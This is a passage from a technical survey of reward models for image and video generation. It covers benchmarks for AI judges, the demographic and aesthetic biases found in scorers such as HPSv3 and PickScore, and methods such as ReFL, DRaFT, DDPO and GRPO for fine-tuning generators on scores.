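Accuracy can also vary widely between kinds of pairs, which an average doesn't show. In image generation, Gemini 3 Pro was right on 79.7 percent of pairs from two different generators but only 70.4 percent of pairs from a single generator. The second figure matters more for fine-tuning, which compares outputs of one generator. On reasoning pairs where only one response contained an image, GPT-5 was right 88.2 percent of the time when people preferred the response with the image, but 38.9 percent when they preferred the text-only response.

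Hu and colleagues also had seven judges select the best of eight outputs on other benchmarks. Judges with higher accuracy selected better outputs, with a correlation above 0.8 for every task and generator. Selection by GPT-5 raised the generator FLUX's score on a set of image prompts from 73 to 79 percent. All seven judges were vision-language models, so this doesn't show that the correlation would hold for scorers like PickScore.

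### Benchmarks for other media

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) states a criterion in words for each comparison, whereas most tests treat one output as better overall. Of two pictures of a kitchen, one might be preferred for coziness and the other for a realistic layout. A scorer that takes only the prompt and the image as input can't adjust its scores to suit the criterion. The benchmark, presented at the ICLR conference, has 3,725 pairs across nine tasks, including some with video and audio.

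Two different benchmarks from the same year are named Omni-RewardBench, and their scores aren't comparable. The one from the ACL conference, by Chan, Zhou and colleagues, tests judges that generate their verdicts, across text, audio and visual inputs.

Two video benchmarks are also easy to confuse. *VideoRewardBench* (2025) tests judges of written answers about videos, covering perception, knowledge, reasoning and safety. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 63.2 percent on it. VideoGen-RewardBench, which Wang and colleagues used to test UnifiedReward-Think, has 26,500 human-labeled pairs of generated clips.

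*Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) criticizes VideoRewardBench and the benchmark by Jin and colleagues. Their answers average only 104 and 133 tokens, respectively, much shorter than those of current models that reason before answering. Both benchmarks also run each comparison only once, which leaves position bias uncorrected.

Test pairs can also turn up in training data. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found 326 of VL-RewardBench's 1,247 pairs in the RLAIF-V training set. Models trained on that set got 80 percent of the shared pairs right, while models trained without them got 60 to 64 percent. On the remaining pairs, that lead disappeared. The overlap alone can therefore add 4 or 5 points to a model's overall score.

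### Why an accurate scorer may not be safe to optimize

A test on ordinary outputs weights each kind of error by how often it occurs in those outputs. Suppose a scorer greatly overrates a glossy texture that appears in one image in a thousand. A test with 1,000 pairs will include about two such images, and getting both pairs wrong lowers the scorer's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to notice. But a generator trained on the score can learn to put the texture in every image.

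Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of an error. Overrating a bad image by 0.01 or by 10 lowers accuracy equally if either is enough to change the verdict, but the larger error pushes a generator trained on the scores much more strongly towards producing that image. This may be one reason why versions of the video scorer SoliReward with almost the same accuracy produced generators of different quality.

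Many errors also persist when the judge repeats a comparison. Hu and colleagues took the majority of nine Gemini 2.5 Pro verdicts on each pair, which raised accuracy only from 71.3 to 72.5 percent. If the errors had been independent, accuracy would have risen to about 92 percent. A generator can exploit errors that recur on the same kind of image.

Repeatedly selecting images with a scorer can expose its errors, even without any training. Ma and colleagues had a scorer select the best image from a batch, added noise to that image, and used it as the starting point for the next batch. After a few rounds with PickScore, the images were oversaturated and no longer fit their prompts well, although PickScore does well at judging ordinary pairs and ranking generators. Tests on images with visible defects can catch some of these failures in advance, but only those involving the kinds of defects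 the researchers thought to include.

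## What image scorers reward: beauty, prompt fidelity and the look of people

PickScore is CLIP-H fine-tuned on users' choices, and the two sometimes rank images for the same prompt differently. When Kirstain and colleagues examined these disagreements, they noticed that PickScore often gave a higher score to the more attractive image, sometimes even though it matched the prompt less closely. The two networks have the same structure, so the difference comes from the fine-tuning.

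It is hard to tell from a single score how much an image gained from its looks and how much from matching the prompt. As a rough picture, suppose that

$$r = a \cdot \text{beauty} + b \cdot \text{prompt fidelity}$$

An image for the prompt "a cat on a sofa" can be both beautiful and faithful to the prompt. But if the prompt asks for a murky, badly framed cat, an image can follow it only by being less beautiful. That image scores higher than a prettier, less faithful one only if its gain in fidelity, multiplied by $b$, exceeds its loss of beauty, multiplied by $a$. Such prompts therefore test which quality counts for more.

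### Prompts for ugly pictures

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, created 300 such prompts from COCO captions. For each caption, they randomly chose two to four of 12 qualities, such as lighting, color and detail, and took the description of a bad rating for each from VisionReward's annotation guidelines. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL then worked these descriptions into the caption. One prompt was for a noisy image with poor lighting and no background detail.

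Several generators each made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. The researchers used Qwen3-VL to label which image fit the rewritten prompt better, and its labels agreed closely with human ratings. They dropped ties, then gave each scorer the rewritten prompt and both images. The table shows how often each scorer gave the higher score to the image that Qwen3-VL had labeled the better fit.

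| Network | Main source of its preference data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | None | 96.5% |
| CLIP | None | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Users judging images for their own prompts | 85.1% |
| HPS v1 | Discord users | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Trained annotators | 76.2% |
| MPS | Its own collection | 70.6% |
| HPS v2.1 | An unreleased successor to HPD v2 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Annotators selected by a test, plus older collections | 38.1% |

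The published statistics imply that the deliberately ugly image was the correct choice in at least about 90 percent of pairs. HPSv3 therefore scored the conventional image higher in roughly six out of ten pairs. For the prompt about the noisy, badly lit scene, it gave 11.56 to the conventional image and 0.17 to the one that matched the prompt.

CLIP and BLIP did well without any preference training, so Guo and colleagues conclude that the prompts weren't too complicated and that preference training caused the failures. The test can't fully establish this, because a network that scored rough images higher would also do well when the rough image is nearly always correct.

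The ranking of the scorers suggests a more specific cause. The two trained on users' choices did best among the preference scorers. Someone who asks for a grim picture is likely to choose the grim one, and a scorer trained on that choice learns to favor images that match the request. The annotators for HPD v2 followed written rules that put attractiveness before prompt fidelity, and ChatGPT had removed many style requests from their prompts. Scorers trained on their judgments therefore had few chances to learn that a flaw can be intentional. The comparison can't confirm this explanation, because the scorers also differ in their starting networks and training images.

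To test whether scorers recognize the emotion a prompt describes, researchers generated pictures of happy people, then edited each one so that the person looked angry, afraid or sad while everything else stayed as similar as possible. Each scorer rated both versions against a prompt describing the negative emotion. HPSv3 usually scored the smiling face higher, and was correct 19 percent of the time for anger, 32 percent for fear and 44 percent for sadness. BLIP was correct 96, 79 and 95 percent of the time. ImageReward was near chance on anger and fear, at 55 and 49 percent.

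Generators tuned on such scores can become worse at showing the same emotions. The researchers compared FLUX with a version that other developers had tuned on HPS v2.1 and CLIP scores, using BLIP to rate how clearly each face showed the requested emotion. With tuning, the rating fell from 0.51 to 0.27 for angry faces and rose from 0.50 to 0.61 for happy ones.

Real photographs give a similar result. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 pictures from a photography site that deliberately used blur, grain, harsh exposure or similar effects. For each picture, a language model wrote one caption that included the effect and another that described only the content, and a generator made a clean picture from the second caption. HPSv3 scored both pictures against the full caption and rated the clean one 5.90 points higher on average, and 13.2 points higher for effects that imitate damaged film. Ignoring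 the spread in HPSv3's predictions, a gap of 5.9 corresponds to a predicted 99.7 percent chance that an annotator would pick the clean picture. Part of the gap may reflect the polished look of generated images, since only the clean picture in each pair was generated.

HPSv3 scores Edvard Munch's *The Scream* at 5.23, while attractive generated images typically score 10 to 15. This comparison is weak evidence. About 10,000 other paintings averaged 5.86, so *The Scream* scores close to an ordinary painting, and its bleakness may have lowered its score only slightly. The zero point of the scores can also differ from prompt to prompt, so a painting's 5 and a generated landscape's 12 may not be comparable. The photographs are better evidence because both pictures in a pair had the same prompt.

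### One taste for everyone

Guo and colleagues argue against tuning generators to a single, supposedly universal taste. They see a generator as a tool, like Photoshop, that should make what its users explicitly request. If a scorer gives the requested image a low score, a generator tuned on that score learns to make something else. Users may then adapt their requests to what the generator will produce, which the researchers call "reversed alignment". They also cite Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which people replace a rich value with a simple measure of it. For example, someone who wanted to be healthy may end up pursuing a step count instead.

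They also question whose taste the average represents. About 89 percent of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40. All had to agree with professional artists to be hired, and the model was trained only on pairs on which the annotators agreed almost completely. A taste for unconventional images would show up mostly in the pairs that this filter removed.

One defense of average preferences is that the image most people like is the best guess when the prompt doesn't mention style and the developer knows nothing about the user. Guo and colleagues accept general preferences as a default, provided the system follows the user's request when there is one. HPSv3 doesn't meet that condition, because its scores favor general preferences over an explicit request for an angry face.

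One could also reply that the rewritten prompts describe technical faults, which a good scorer should penalize. The researchers answer that, of their 12 qualities, only a lack of clarity could count as a fault, and that photographers use even blur deliberately. This seems right for emotion and color, but it is less clear for some of the prompts, which combine several randomly drawn bad ratings in a way few artists would request.

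The results are also weaker evidence against using average preferences than the argument suggests. PickScore, trained on the pooled choices of thousands of people, still picked the requested image 85 percent of the time, so pooling doesn't by itself make a scorer ignore requests for ugliness. A scorer can learn to respect such requests if its training data contain enough of them and the people judging the images take them seriously.

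### Attractive faces

A prompt such as "a photo of a face" doesn't specify how attractive the face should be, so the score depends on the scorer's default preference. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) first tested the human preferences that such scorers learn from. Forty-seven participants each ranked 20 sets of four faces. They believed a computer had generated every face, but two in each set were real photographs. One group ranked the images by fidelity and quality, the other by aesthetic preference. Participants then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

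The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set. None was labeled "blurry", so neither photograph in a set should have had much of an advantage in realism. Participants still tended to rank the face they found more attractive above the other. If attractiveness had no effect, a result at least this strong would occur less than 0.2 percent of the time under either instruction.

Attractiveness had a stronger effect when people were asked to rank by aesthetic preference than by fidelity, and a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. Asking about fidelity therefore seems to reduce the bias but not remove it. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so placing a face first may have led some of them to rate it as more attractive.

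To see how this could affect a leaderboard, Mannering and colleagues used the rankings to simulate Elo ratings for two imaginary generators. One consisted of the less attractive real photographs and the other of the more attractive synthetic faces, with average attractiveness ratings of 34.1 and 67.9. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the synthetic faces led by an average of about 124 Elo points, equivalent to winning 67 percent of comparisons. The researchers then paired attractive real faces with less attractive synthetic ones. The real faces led by 12 Elo points, a win rate of about 52 percent, but the gap in attractiveness ratings was also smaller, at 9.8 points instead of 33.8.

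The simulation shows that people can rank a set of synthetic faces well above real photographs. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't measure the error in any existing leaderboard. They chose the faces to make the contrast large, and most votes on a public leaderboard are on pictures of other things.

#### The same bias in scorers

The researchers next took 100 face photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection with labels for 40 attributes, including a pointed nose, pale skin and "attractive". They used a network that can strengthen or weaken one attribute at a time to make four edits of each photograph per attribute, at random strengths, which gave 16,000 images. For each attribute, they calculated the correlation between the strength of the edit and the score.

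| Scorer | Correlation with "attractive" | Strongest attribute |
|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | 0.68 | Attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractive |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |

The strongest correlation was with heavy makeup for CLIP (−0.33) and with blond hair for the LAION aesthetic predictor (0.37). Neither had "attractive" among its top five attributes. PickScore and HPS v2.1 both start from CLIP, so their preference for attractive faces probably comes from the human choices rather than the pretrained network. HPSv3 starts from Qwen2-VL, for which the experiment has no matching control.

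Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward shows weaker bias because its annotators' instructions put the least emphasis on personal taste. Their participants' rankings support this idea. But ImageReward also builds on BLIP, so comparing the scorers can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the starting network.

When the network edits a face to make it more "attractive", the face may also look younger or contain fewer visual errors. To avoid this problem, the researchers also ran HPSv3 on unedited photographs. The correlation between score and attractiveness was 0.35 in each of two collections, so attractiveness accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in HPSv3's scores there. This moderate effect is smaller than the one in the edited images.

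Detailed captions of each edited image weakened the correlation for most scorers and removed it for ImageReward, so the bias matters most when the prompt contains little detail.

#### Correcting the scores

Mannering and colleagues also tried to remove the bias after training. They trained a separate network to predict a face's attractiveness, $A$, and adjusted the score $S$ with a simple formula:

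$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

A negative $\beta_0$ takes away some of the advantage that attractive faces have. To find the two constants, they minimized

$$\|S - \hat S\|^2 + \lambda\, I(A;\hat S)$$

The first term keeps the adjusted scores close to the original ones. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the adjusted score, which is zero when neither helps predict the other. The constants were fitted on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested on 9,000 more. The correlation between HPSv3's scores and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 images. Across four scorers and all five generators, correlations of 0.07 to 0.35 fell to 0.11 or less.

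The correction depends on the network that predicts attractiveness, which reflects the tastes of the people who labeled its training photographs. Ordinary preference accuracy is also a poor test of the correction, because if annotators favor attractive faces, a scorer without that bias should predict their choices slightly less well. Developers would need comparisons from judges instructed to ignore attractiveness.

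### Race, gender and sexualized images

Another way to learn what a scorer rewards is to change an image step by step so that its score rises, then look at what changed. ReNO, short for reward-based noise optimization, does this without retraining the generator. It works with generators that turn noise into an image in a single step, which makes it practical to trace the score's gradient back to the noise. Let $G(\varepsilon, x)$ be the image that the generator makes from noise $\varepsilon$ for prompt $x$. ReNO looks for noise that raises

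$$J(\varepsilon) = \lambda\, r\big(x, G(\varepsilon, x)\big) + K(\varepsilon)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the score counts and $K$ is a term that regularizes the noise. Each step adds a small multiple of the gradient $\nabla J(\varepsilon)$ to the current noise. The generator's weights and the prompt stay the same, so only the noise can raise the score.

Mannering and colleagues applied 20 such steps with HPS v2.1 to the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". Images from the generator PixArt-α initially followed the prompt, with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the average rose to 0.87 after optimization. The images' scores rose as they moved away from the prompt, even though HPS v2.1 had "unattractive" in its input throughout. In another run, with 300 images and three prompts, 61 faces changed from male to female and three from female to male,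 according to a classifier. Most of the faces that changed age group became younger.

Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO to study sexualization. Their prompts asked for full-body photos of a woman or a man, often specifying one of six racial or ethnic groups and one of 35 everyday situations, such as holding a book or riding a bike. They ran ReNO for 100 steps with each scorer and three generators. A classifier sorted the images from before and after optimization into four levels of sexual content, and they flagged any image rated above "neutral".

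PickScore caused the largest increase in the share of images flagged after optimization, 19 percentage points for images of women and 7 for images of men. With PickScore and a version of PixArt-α, the overall increase was 25 points. The share of the visible person that was bare skin, excluding the face, also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

This tendency plausibly comes from the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users, but the experiment tests only already trained scorers, so it can't separate the effect of the users' tastes from the effect of the images the generators offered them.

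#### Changes of race

For race, the prompts named only an occupation, as in "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Generators tend to produce little variety for such prompts, so Abdel Magid and colleagues first searched for noise that made the generator show a particular kind of person, such as a Black woman, without the prompt mentioning race or gender. They then ran ReNO from that noise. They classified the people in the images by comparing the images' CLIP embeddings with those of photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender.

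Optimizing for HPS's score turned 89.2 percent of the images that didn't show a White person into images that did, compared with 76.1 percent for ImageReward and 36.2 percent for CLIP. Images that already showed a White person almost always still did afterward. Optimizing for ImageReward's score also turned more than 39 percent of the women into men, and optimizing for CLIP's turned more than 26 percent.

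The effect depends on whether the score is raised or lowered, so a drift back to the generators' defaults can't explain all of it. The generators rarely produce these people by default, so the researchers had to search for starting noise that did, and almost any disturbance might push the images back toward the default. To test this, they also ran ReNO in reverse, lowering the score instead of raising it. The people shown then kept their original race more often, and with HPS and ImageReward, more of the images that did change came to show Black people.

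HPS builds on CLIP, so the gap between 36.2 and 89.2 percent suggests that preference training made an existing tendency much stronger. The comparison is only approximate, because the two scores have very different ranges and the weights the researchers gave them, 5 for HPS and 0.01 for CLIP, may not have made their influence equal.

#### Scores for matched images

The researchers also scored existing sets of images that show similar scenes with people of different races and genders. On average, HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest. They did so even when the prompt described the person as "dishonest", so the models seem to give images of White people a constant bonus rather than associate White people with good qualities.

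VQAScore behaved differently: it ranked images of White people highest for flattering prompts and much lower for unflattering ones. It scores an image using a vision-language model's answer to whether the image shows the text. Because VQAScore has no training on preferences, this ordinary stereotype must come from what the underlying model had already learned.

Scores for men and women differed most for occupations. Scorers tended to favor the gender that holds the majority of jobs in an occupation according to US labor statistics. However, they also favored men in many occupations with a majority of women, but didn't favor women in any occupation with a majority of men.

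### From human choices to generated videos

The studies described so far examine finished scorers. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tracked gender and ethnicity from people's preference choices, through the scorers, to a video generator tuned on the scorers' ratings.

The first comparison used pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman doing the same thing, such as baking or reading. In HPD v2, people favored the man for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, they favored the woman for 11 of 18, which is close to an even split. White people appeared in 43 percent of the preferred images in HPD v2 and 40 percent in Pick-a-Pic. These shares depend on how often the generators produced images of White people, as well as on what people preferred.

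Next, the researchers made images of men and women from seven ethnic groups doing 42 activities. They scored each image against a prompt that left out the gender, then subtracted the women's average from the men's, in units of the score's standard deviation. CLIP scored women slightly higher, at −0.07. HPS v2.0, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on HPD v2, scored men much higher, at +0.60, so preference training introduced the gap in men's favor. PickScore, at −0.12, hardly differed from CLIP.

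Finally, they tuned copies of a video generator on the different scores and counted the men and women in the resulting videos. Their index is the number of men minus the number of women, divided by the total. The table shows this index converted to the share of men.

| Scorer used for tuning | Score gap, men minus women | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPS v2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
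| HPS v2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Scorer trained to favor men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Scorer trained to favor women | −0.74 | 65% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that preference data can cause such a bias. Cai and colleagues trained both scorers from the same CLIP network on the same 2.94 million image pairs, along with some ordinary pairs from HPD v2. The image of the man was always labeled as preferred in one training set, and the image of the woman in the other. Only the labels differed, so they caused the difference between the scorers.

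The size of a scorer's bias is a poor guide to its effect, because optimization can turn a small average difference into a large change in what the generator produces. HPS v2.1 favored women only slightly, yet tuning on it changed the share of men in the generated images more than tuning on the scorer that strongly favored women.

Tuning on HPS v2.0, HPS v2.1 or PickScore barely changed the White majority in the videos. Cai and colleagues report that tuning on the two HPS versions reduced the overrepresentation of White people. Their index takes each group's actual share and subtracts the share it would have if all groups were equally represented, but the published values add up only if the calculation includes just the groups that appeared in the videos. Fewer groups appeared after tuning, so the equal share rose and the index fell. Converted back to plain shares, White people made up 89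 percent of those shown before tuning, 87 percent after tuning on HPS v2.0, 93 percent after HPS v2.1 and 88 percent after PickScore.

The scorers' preferences between ethnic groups were also small in this study. HPS v2.0 gave White people slightly less than an equal share, but Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranked White people first. The two studies used different images and prompts, and possibly different versions of the scorer, so any claim that HPS favors one ethnic group should include the test it is based on. More kinds of evidence support the finding that scorers tend to favor attractive faces.

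### What the LAION predictor keeps

Developers have used the LAION aesthetic predictor at an earlier stage, to choose which images a generator learns from. Taylor and colleagues examined LAION's collection of about 1.2 billion images that score at least 4.5. Only about 625,000 of them reach 6.5, a common threshold for high quality.

Captions that mention women are more common among images that score above 6.5 than in the whole collection, while captions that mention men or LGBTQ people are less common. Above that threshold, 15,706 captions contain "woman" or "women", 102 contain "gay" or "gays" and nine contain "transgender". Captions that mention Christians, Hindus or Buddhists are overrepresented, and those that mention Jews or Muslims are underrepresented. Captions are only a rough guide to who is in a picture, since most don't mention a person's religion or sexuality. But a developer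 who applies the threshold loses the low-scoring images whatever the reason for their scores.

The predictor's scores for 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York show a similar narrowing. Only 177 score 6.5 or higher. These include 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints and 26 watercolors, but none come from the departments for Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. Taylor and colleagues describe this as an imperial gaze, a habit of judging all art by Western taste.

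The medium may explain much of the pattern. The median score is 4.71 for the department for Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas, 4.72 for European sculpture and decorative arts, and 4.29 for Greek and Roman art, the lowest of any department. These departments hold many three-dimensional objects, Western and non-Western alike, and the predictor gives higher scores to flat, realistic pictures of landscapes and people. A generator trained on the selected images would still get very little art from cultures whose best-known works are masks, vessels or textiles.

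Few people shaped the predictor's taste. It learned from the contest photographs, a set of generated images for which the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4 percent of the ratings, and a set of logos rated by 18 people. Schuhmann, who built it, chose its structure by looking at the results and weighted the three sets according to what he called his "subjective taste". The contest data also recorded how much voters disagreed, and the researchers who collected it found that the pictures with the most divided votes tended to be unconventional. The predictor learned only from the average votes.

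### Scoring for one person

If people's tastes differ, a scorer could learn each person's taste separately, but one user supplies only a few dozen choices, far too few to train a whole network. Some earlier methods had people describe their likes and dislikes, while others had a vision-language model summarize each user's past choices. *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates a short list of weights for each user directly from their choices.

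They began with 512 visual attributes, such as art styles, color palettes and moods. A vision-language model marked which of them were present in each of 50,000 Pick-a-Pic images. A second network then compressed these labels into 50 numbers per image, and a third learned to produce 50 scores, $s(x,y)$, from a prompt and an image. All users share these scores. The personal score for user $u$ is a weighted sum,

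$$r_u(x,y) = (g + b_u) \cdot s(x,y)$$

where $g$ contains the average weights of all users and $b_u$ contains the user's departures from them. Training fits the weights with the Bradley–Terry model and penalizes large values of $b_u$. Someone with ten recorded choices therefore stays close to the average, while someone with hundreds can move further away. The researchers alternated between fitting the users' weights and improving the shared scores.

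In a test on 631 Pick-a-Pic users, with 50 comparisons from each set aside, personal weights predicted 77.1 percent of the set-aside choices, compared with 69.5 percent for a single set of weights. The gain was between 5.5 and 7.9 percentage points in every group of users, including those with only 11 to 20 choices for training.

This is the most direct evidence that average preferences miss predictable differences between people, but taste may not explain the whole gain. Consecutive comparisons in Pick-a-Pic often share a prompt and an image, because the winning image stays on the screen. If these comparisons were split between training and test data, personal weights could help by fitting the picture a user favored in a single session. Splitting the data by prompt would measure lasting taste more clearly.

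Bai and colleagues then adjusted the starting noise of Stable Diffusion 3.5 to raise each user's personal score, much as ReNO does. GPT-5.5 compared the results with the generator's ordinary images, using a profile of each user that it had built from ten recorded choices. It chose the personalized image 63.0 percent of the time. Adding a written profile to the prompt gave 55.7 percent, and fine-tuning the generator on such profiles gave 58.5 percent. The users didn't judge the images, so these figures depend on how well GPT-5.5 infers a person's taste from ten choices.

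PickScore gave the personalized image the higher score in only 47.6 percent of pairs, and HPS in 52.0 percent. If GPT-5.5's judgments are right, an ordinary scorer can miss an improvement that matters to a particular user. The researchers note that a personal scorer can reinforce a user's prejudices and that its weights may reveal sensitive information about the user.

Personal weights don't resolve the conflict between beauty and prompt fidelity either, because they stay the same for every prompt. If a user nearly always chooses bright, polished pictures, their weights will lower the score of a dark, ugly image even when the user asks for one.

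## Fine-tuning a generator on a score

A scorer gives one rating to a finished image, but the generator ran dozens of times to make it. The main fine-tuning methods differ in how they use that rating to update the generator's weights. Below, $x$ is the prompt, $y_T$ the starting noise, $y_t$ the partly denoised image with $t$ steps left, $y_0$ the finished image and $\theta$ the generator's weights.

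The simplest approach is to generate images, score them, and continue ordinary training on the best ones. Xu and colleagues tested one such method, RAFT, in 2023, with ImageReward as the scorer. People preferred its images to the original generator's 49.9 percent of the time after one round and 21.0 percent after three. A second method, which trains on all the images but gives more weight to those that scored higher, reached 39.5 percent. Both methods had worked in their developers' own experiments, but Xu and colleagues used more varied and complex prompts.

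### Backpropagating through the scorer

An image scorer is a neural network, so software can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score. The chain rule extends this calculation to the generator's weights:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial r}{\partial y_0}\,\frac{\partial y_0}{\partial \theta}$$

The second factor is hard to compute because the finished image depends on the weights through every denoising step.

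ReFL (reward feedback learning), which Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward, goes back through only one step. They had noticed that a generator can jump from a partly denoised image straight to a guess at the finished one. When it jumped within the first 15 of 40 steps, ImageReward gave every guess a low score. After step 30, the scores mostly separated good images from bad ones. One round of ReFL therefore works like this:

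1. Start from noise and denoise without recording gradients, stopping at a random point in the last ten steps.
2. Run the generator once more, this time recording gradients, and predict the finished image from its noise estimate $\epsilon_\theta$. If $y_t$ consists of the image times $\alpha_t$ plus noise times $\sigma_t$, the prediction is $\hat y_0 = (y_t - \sigma_t \epsilon_\theta)/\alpha_t$.
3. Score $\hat y_0$ and adjust the weights to raise the score.
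4. Train on ordinary captioned images with the generator's original loss, which slows overfitting to the scorer.

The two losses are

$$L_{\text{reward}} = \lambda\,\phi\big(r(x,\hat y_0)\big), \qquad L_{\text{pre}} = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(y_t, x)\|^2$$

where $\phi$ turns a higher score into a lower loss, $\lambda$ is a small constant (0.001 in their experiments) and $\epsilon$ is the noise added to a training image.

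People preferred images from the fine-tuned generator to those from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 58.8 percent of comparisons on 466 real users' prompts, and in 58.5 percent on 90 deliberately difficult prompts. These figures and the other 2023 results below are dated because they come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which are much weaker than current generators.

#### DRaFT and AlignProp

Two other methods from 2023 go back through more of the denoising process. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, introduced DRaFT, which maximizes the average score of finished images,

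$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_0)\big]$$

by following its gradient through the steps that produced them. AlignProp, by Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, does the same but varies how many steps it goes back through.

Memory is the first obstacle, because backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every step. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that 50 steps of Stable Diffusion would take about 1 terabyte. Both teams use two techniques to reduce this. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each layer's weights $W$ and adds the product of two small matrices, so the layer computes $Wh + BAh$ for an input $h$. Training only $A$ and $B$ reduces the number of trained parameters from 800 million to 800,000 and halves the memory. Gradient checkpointing stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes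 the rest as needed. This brings the memory down to 15 gigabytes but requires more computation.

Backpropagating through every step also makes training unstable. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient grows very large as the number of steps increases. If each step increased it by 10 percent, 5 steps would multiply it by 1.6 and 50 steps by 117. When Prabhudesai and colleagues backpropagated through every step, their generator began producing the same image for every prompt within two passes through the training prompts.

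DRaFT-K backpropagates through only the last $K$ denoising steps. Clark and colleagues got the best trade-off between score and computation with $K = 1$. Training on the last step affects the whole process because the same weights denoise at every step. Another variant, DRaFT-LV, adds fresh noise to the finished image several times, denoises each copy in one step and combines the gradients. With two copies, DRaFT-LV learns about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 with 10 percent more computation.

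AlignProp instead draws the number of steps at random between 0 and 50. People preferred its images to ReFL's 71.2 percent of the time for quality and 65.0 percent for consistency with the prompt, based on 500 judgments per question.

The teams disagree about how many denoising steps to backpropagate through. Using HPS v2 as the scorer, Prabhudesai and colleagues reached an average score of 3.30 with a random number of steps, 3.14 with ten and 2.91 with one. Clark and colleagues used the same scorer and found that fewer steps gave higher scores. Xu and colleagues had found training on the last step alone very unstable, but in Clark and colleagues' test it slightly outperformed Xu and colleagues' ReFL. The teams' training setups differed in several ways, so the results don't identify a best number of steps.

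### Treating denoising steps as actions

Backpropagation requires a differentiable scorer, so it can't use a person's click, the number of objects a detector finds, or a judge's written verdict. Reinforcement learning can use these because it needs only the final number.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat each denoising step as an action. The probability of a finished image is impractical to calculate, because many different paths from noise can lead to it. A single step is much simpler. The generator predicts a mean $\mu_\theta$ for the next, slightly cleaner image, and the sampler draws that image from a normal distribution with this mean and a fixed spread. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), uses the gradient

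$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y_0) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_{t-1} \mid y_t, x) \right]$$

For a normal distribution, the gradient of the log-probability moves the mean towards the value the sampler drew, and the score scales the move. If a path leads to a high-scoring image, the generator becomes more likely to follow it again. DDPO gives every step on the path the same credit because a single score isn't enough to tell which step helped.

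Black and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on rewards that included the LAION aesthetic predictor's score and the size of the compressed image file. Their reinforcement learning method, DDPO, raised each reward more than training on images weighted by their scores did. They also had a vision-language model describe each image and rewarded similarity between the description and the prompt. The original generator had never succeeded with "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have had no successes to reinforce. The generator improved on it because progress on other prompts carried over.

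This flexibility makes training slower, because each image provides only one number, whereas backpropagation shows how to change every pixel to raise the score. On the aesthetic score, Clark and colleagues found their method more than 200 times as fast as DDPO. On HPS v2, AlignProp reached a score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours on the same hardware.

DPOK, by Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, combines the same kind of gradient with a KL penalty. Since the divergence between the distributions of finished images is also impractical to calculate, the penalty adds up the divergences of the individual steps, a sum that can't be smaller than the true divergence. For each prompt, training maximizes

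$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[r(x,y_0)] - \beta \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}\big(p_\theta(y_{t-1}\mid y_t,x)\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}(y_{t-1}\mid y_t,x)\big)\big]$$

where $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the original generator and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. Fan and colleagues also explain why it matters that the images come from the generator in its current state. Training on a fixed set of the original generator's images can only teach it to imitate the best of them. New samples let it move gradually to images that the original would almost never have made, and the scorer rates those too.

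### Comparing images within a group

Newer methods adapt GRPO, the group-relative method that trained judges such as UnifiedReward-Think, to generators. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, and GRPO standardizes their scores as it did for the judge's evaluations. The standardized score of image $i$ is its advantage, $A_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score in the group and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of those scores.

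Training makes steps more likely if they led to images with positive advantages and less likely if the advantages were negative. Subtracting the mean also removes the arbitrary constant $c(x)$ that Bradley–Terry training leaves in every prompt's scores. In DDPO's formula, that constant doesn't change the average update, but it makes individual updates noisier.

To reuse each group for several updates, training compares the current probability of a step with its probability when the generator made the image:

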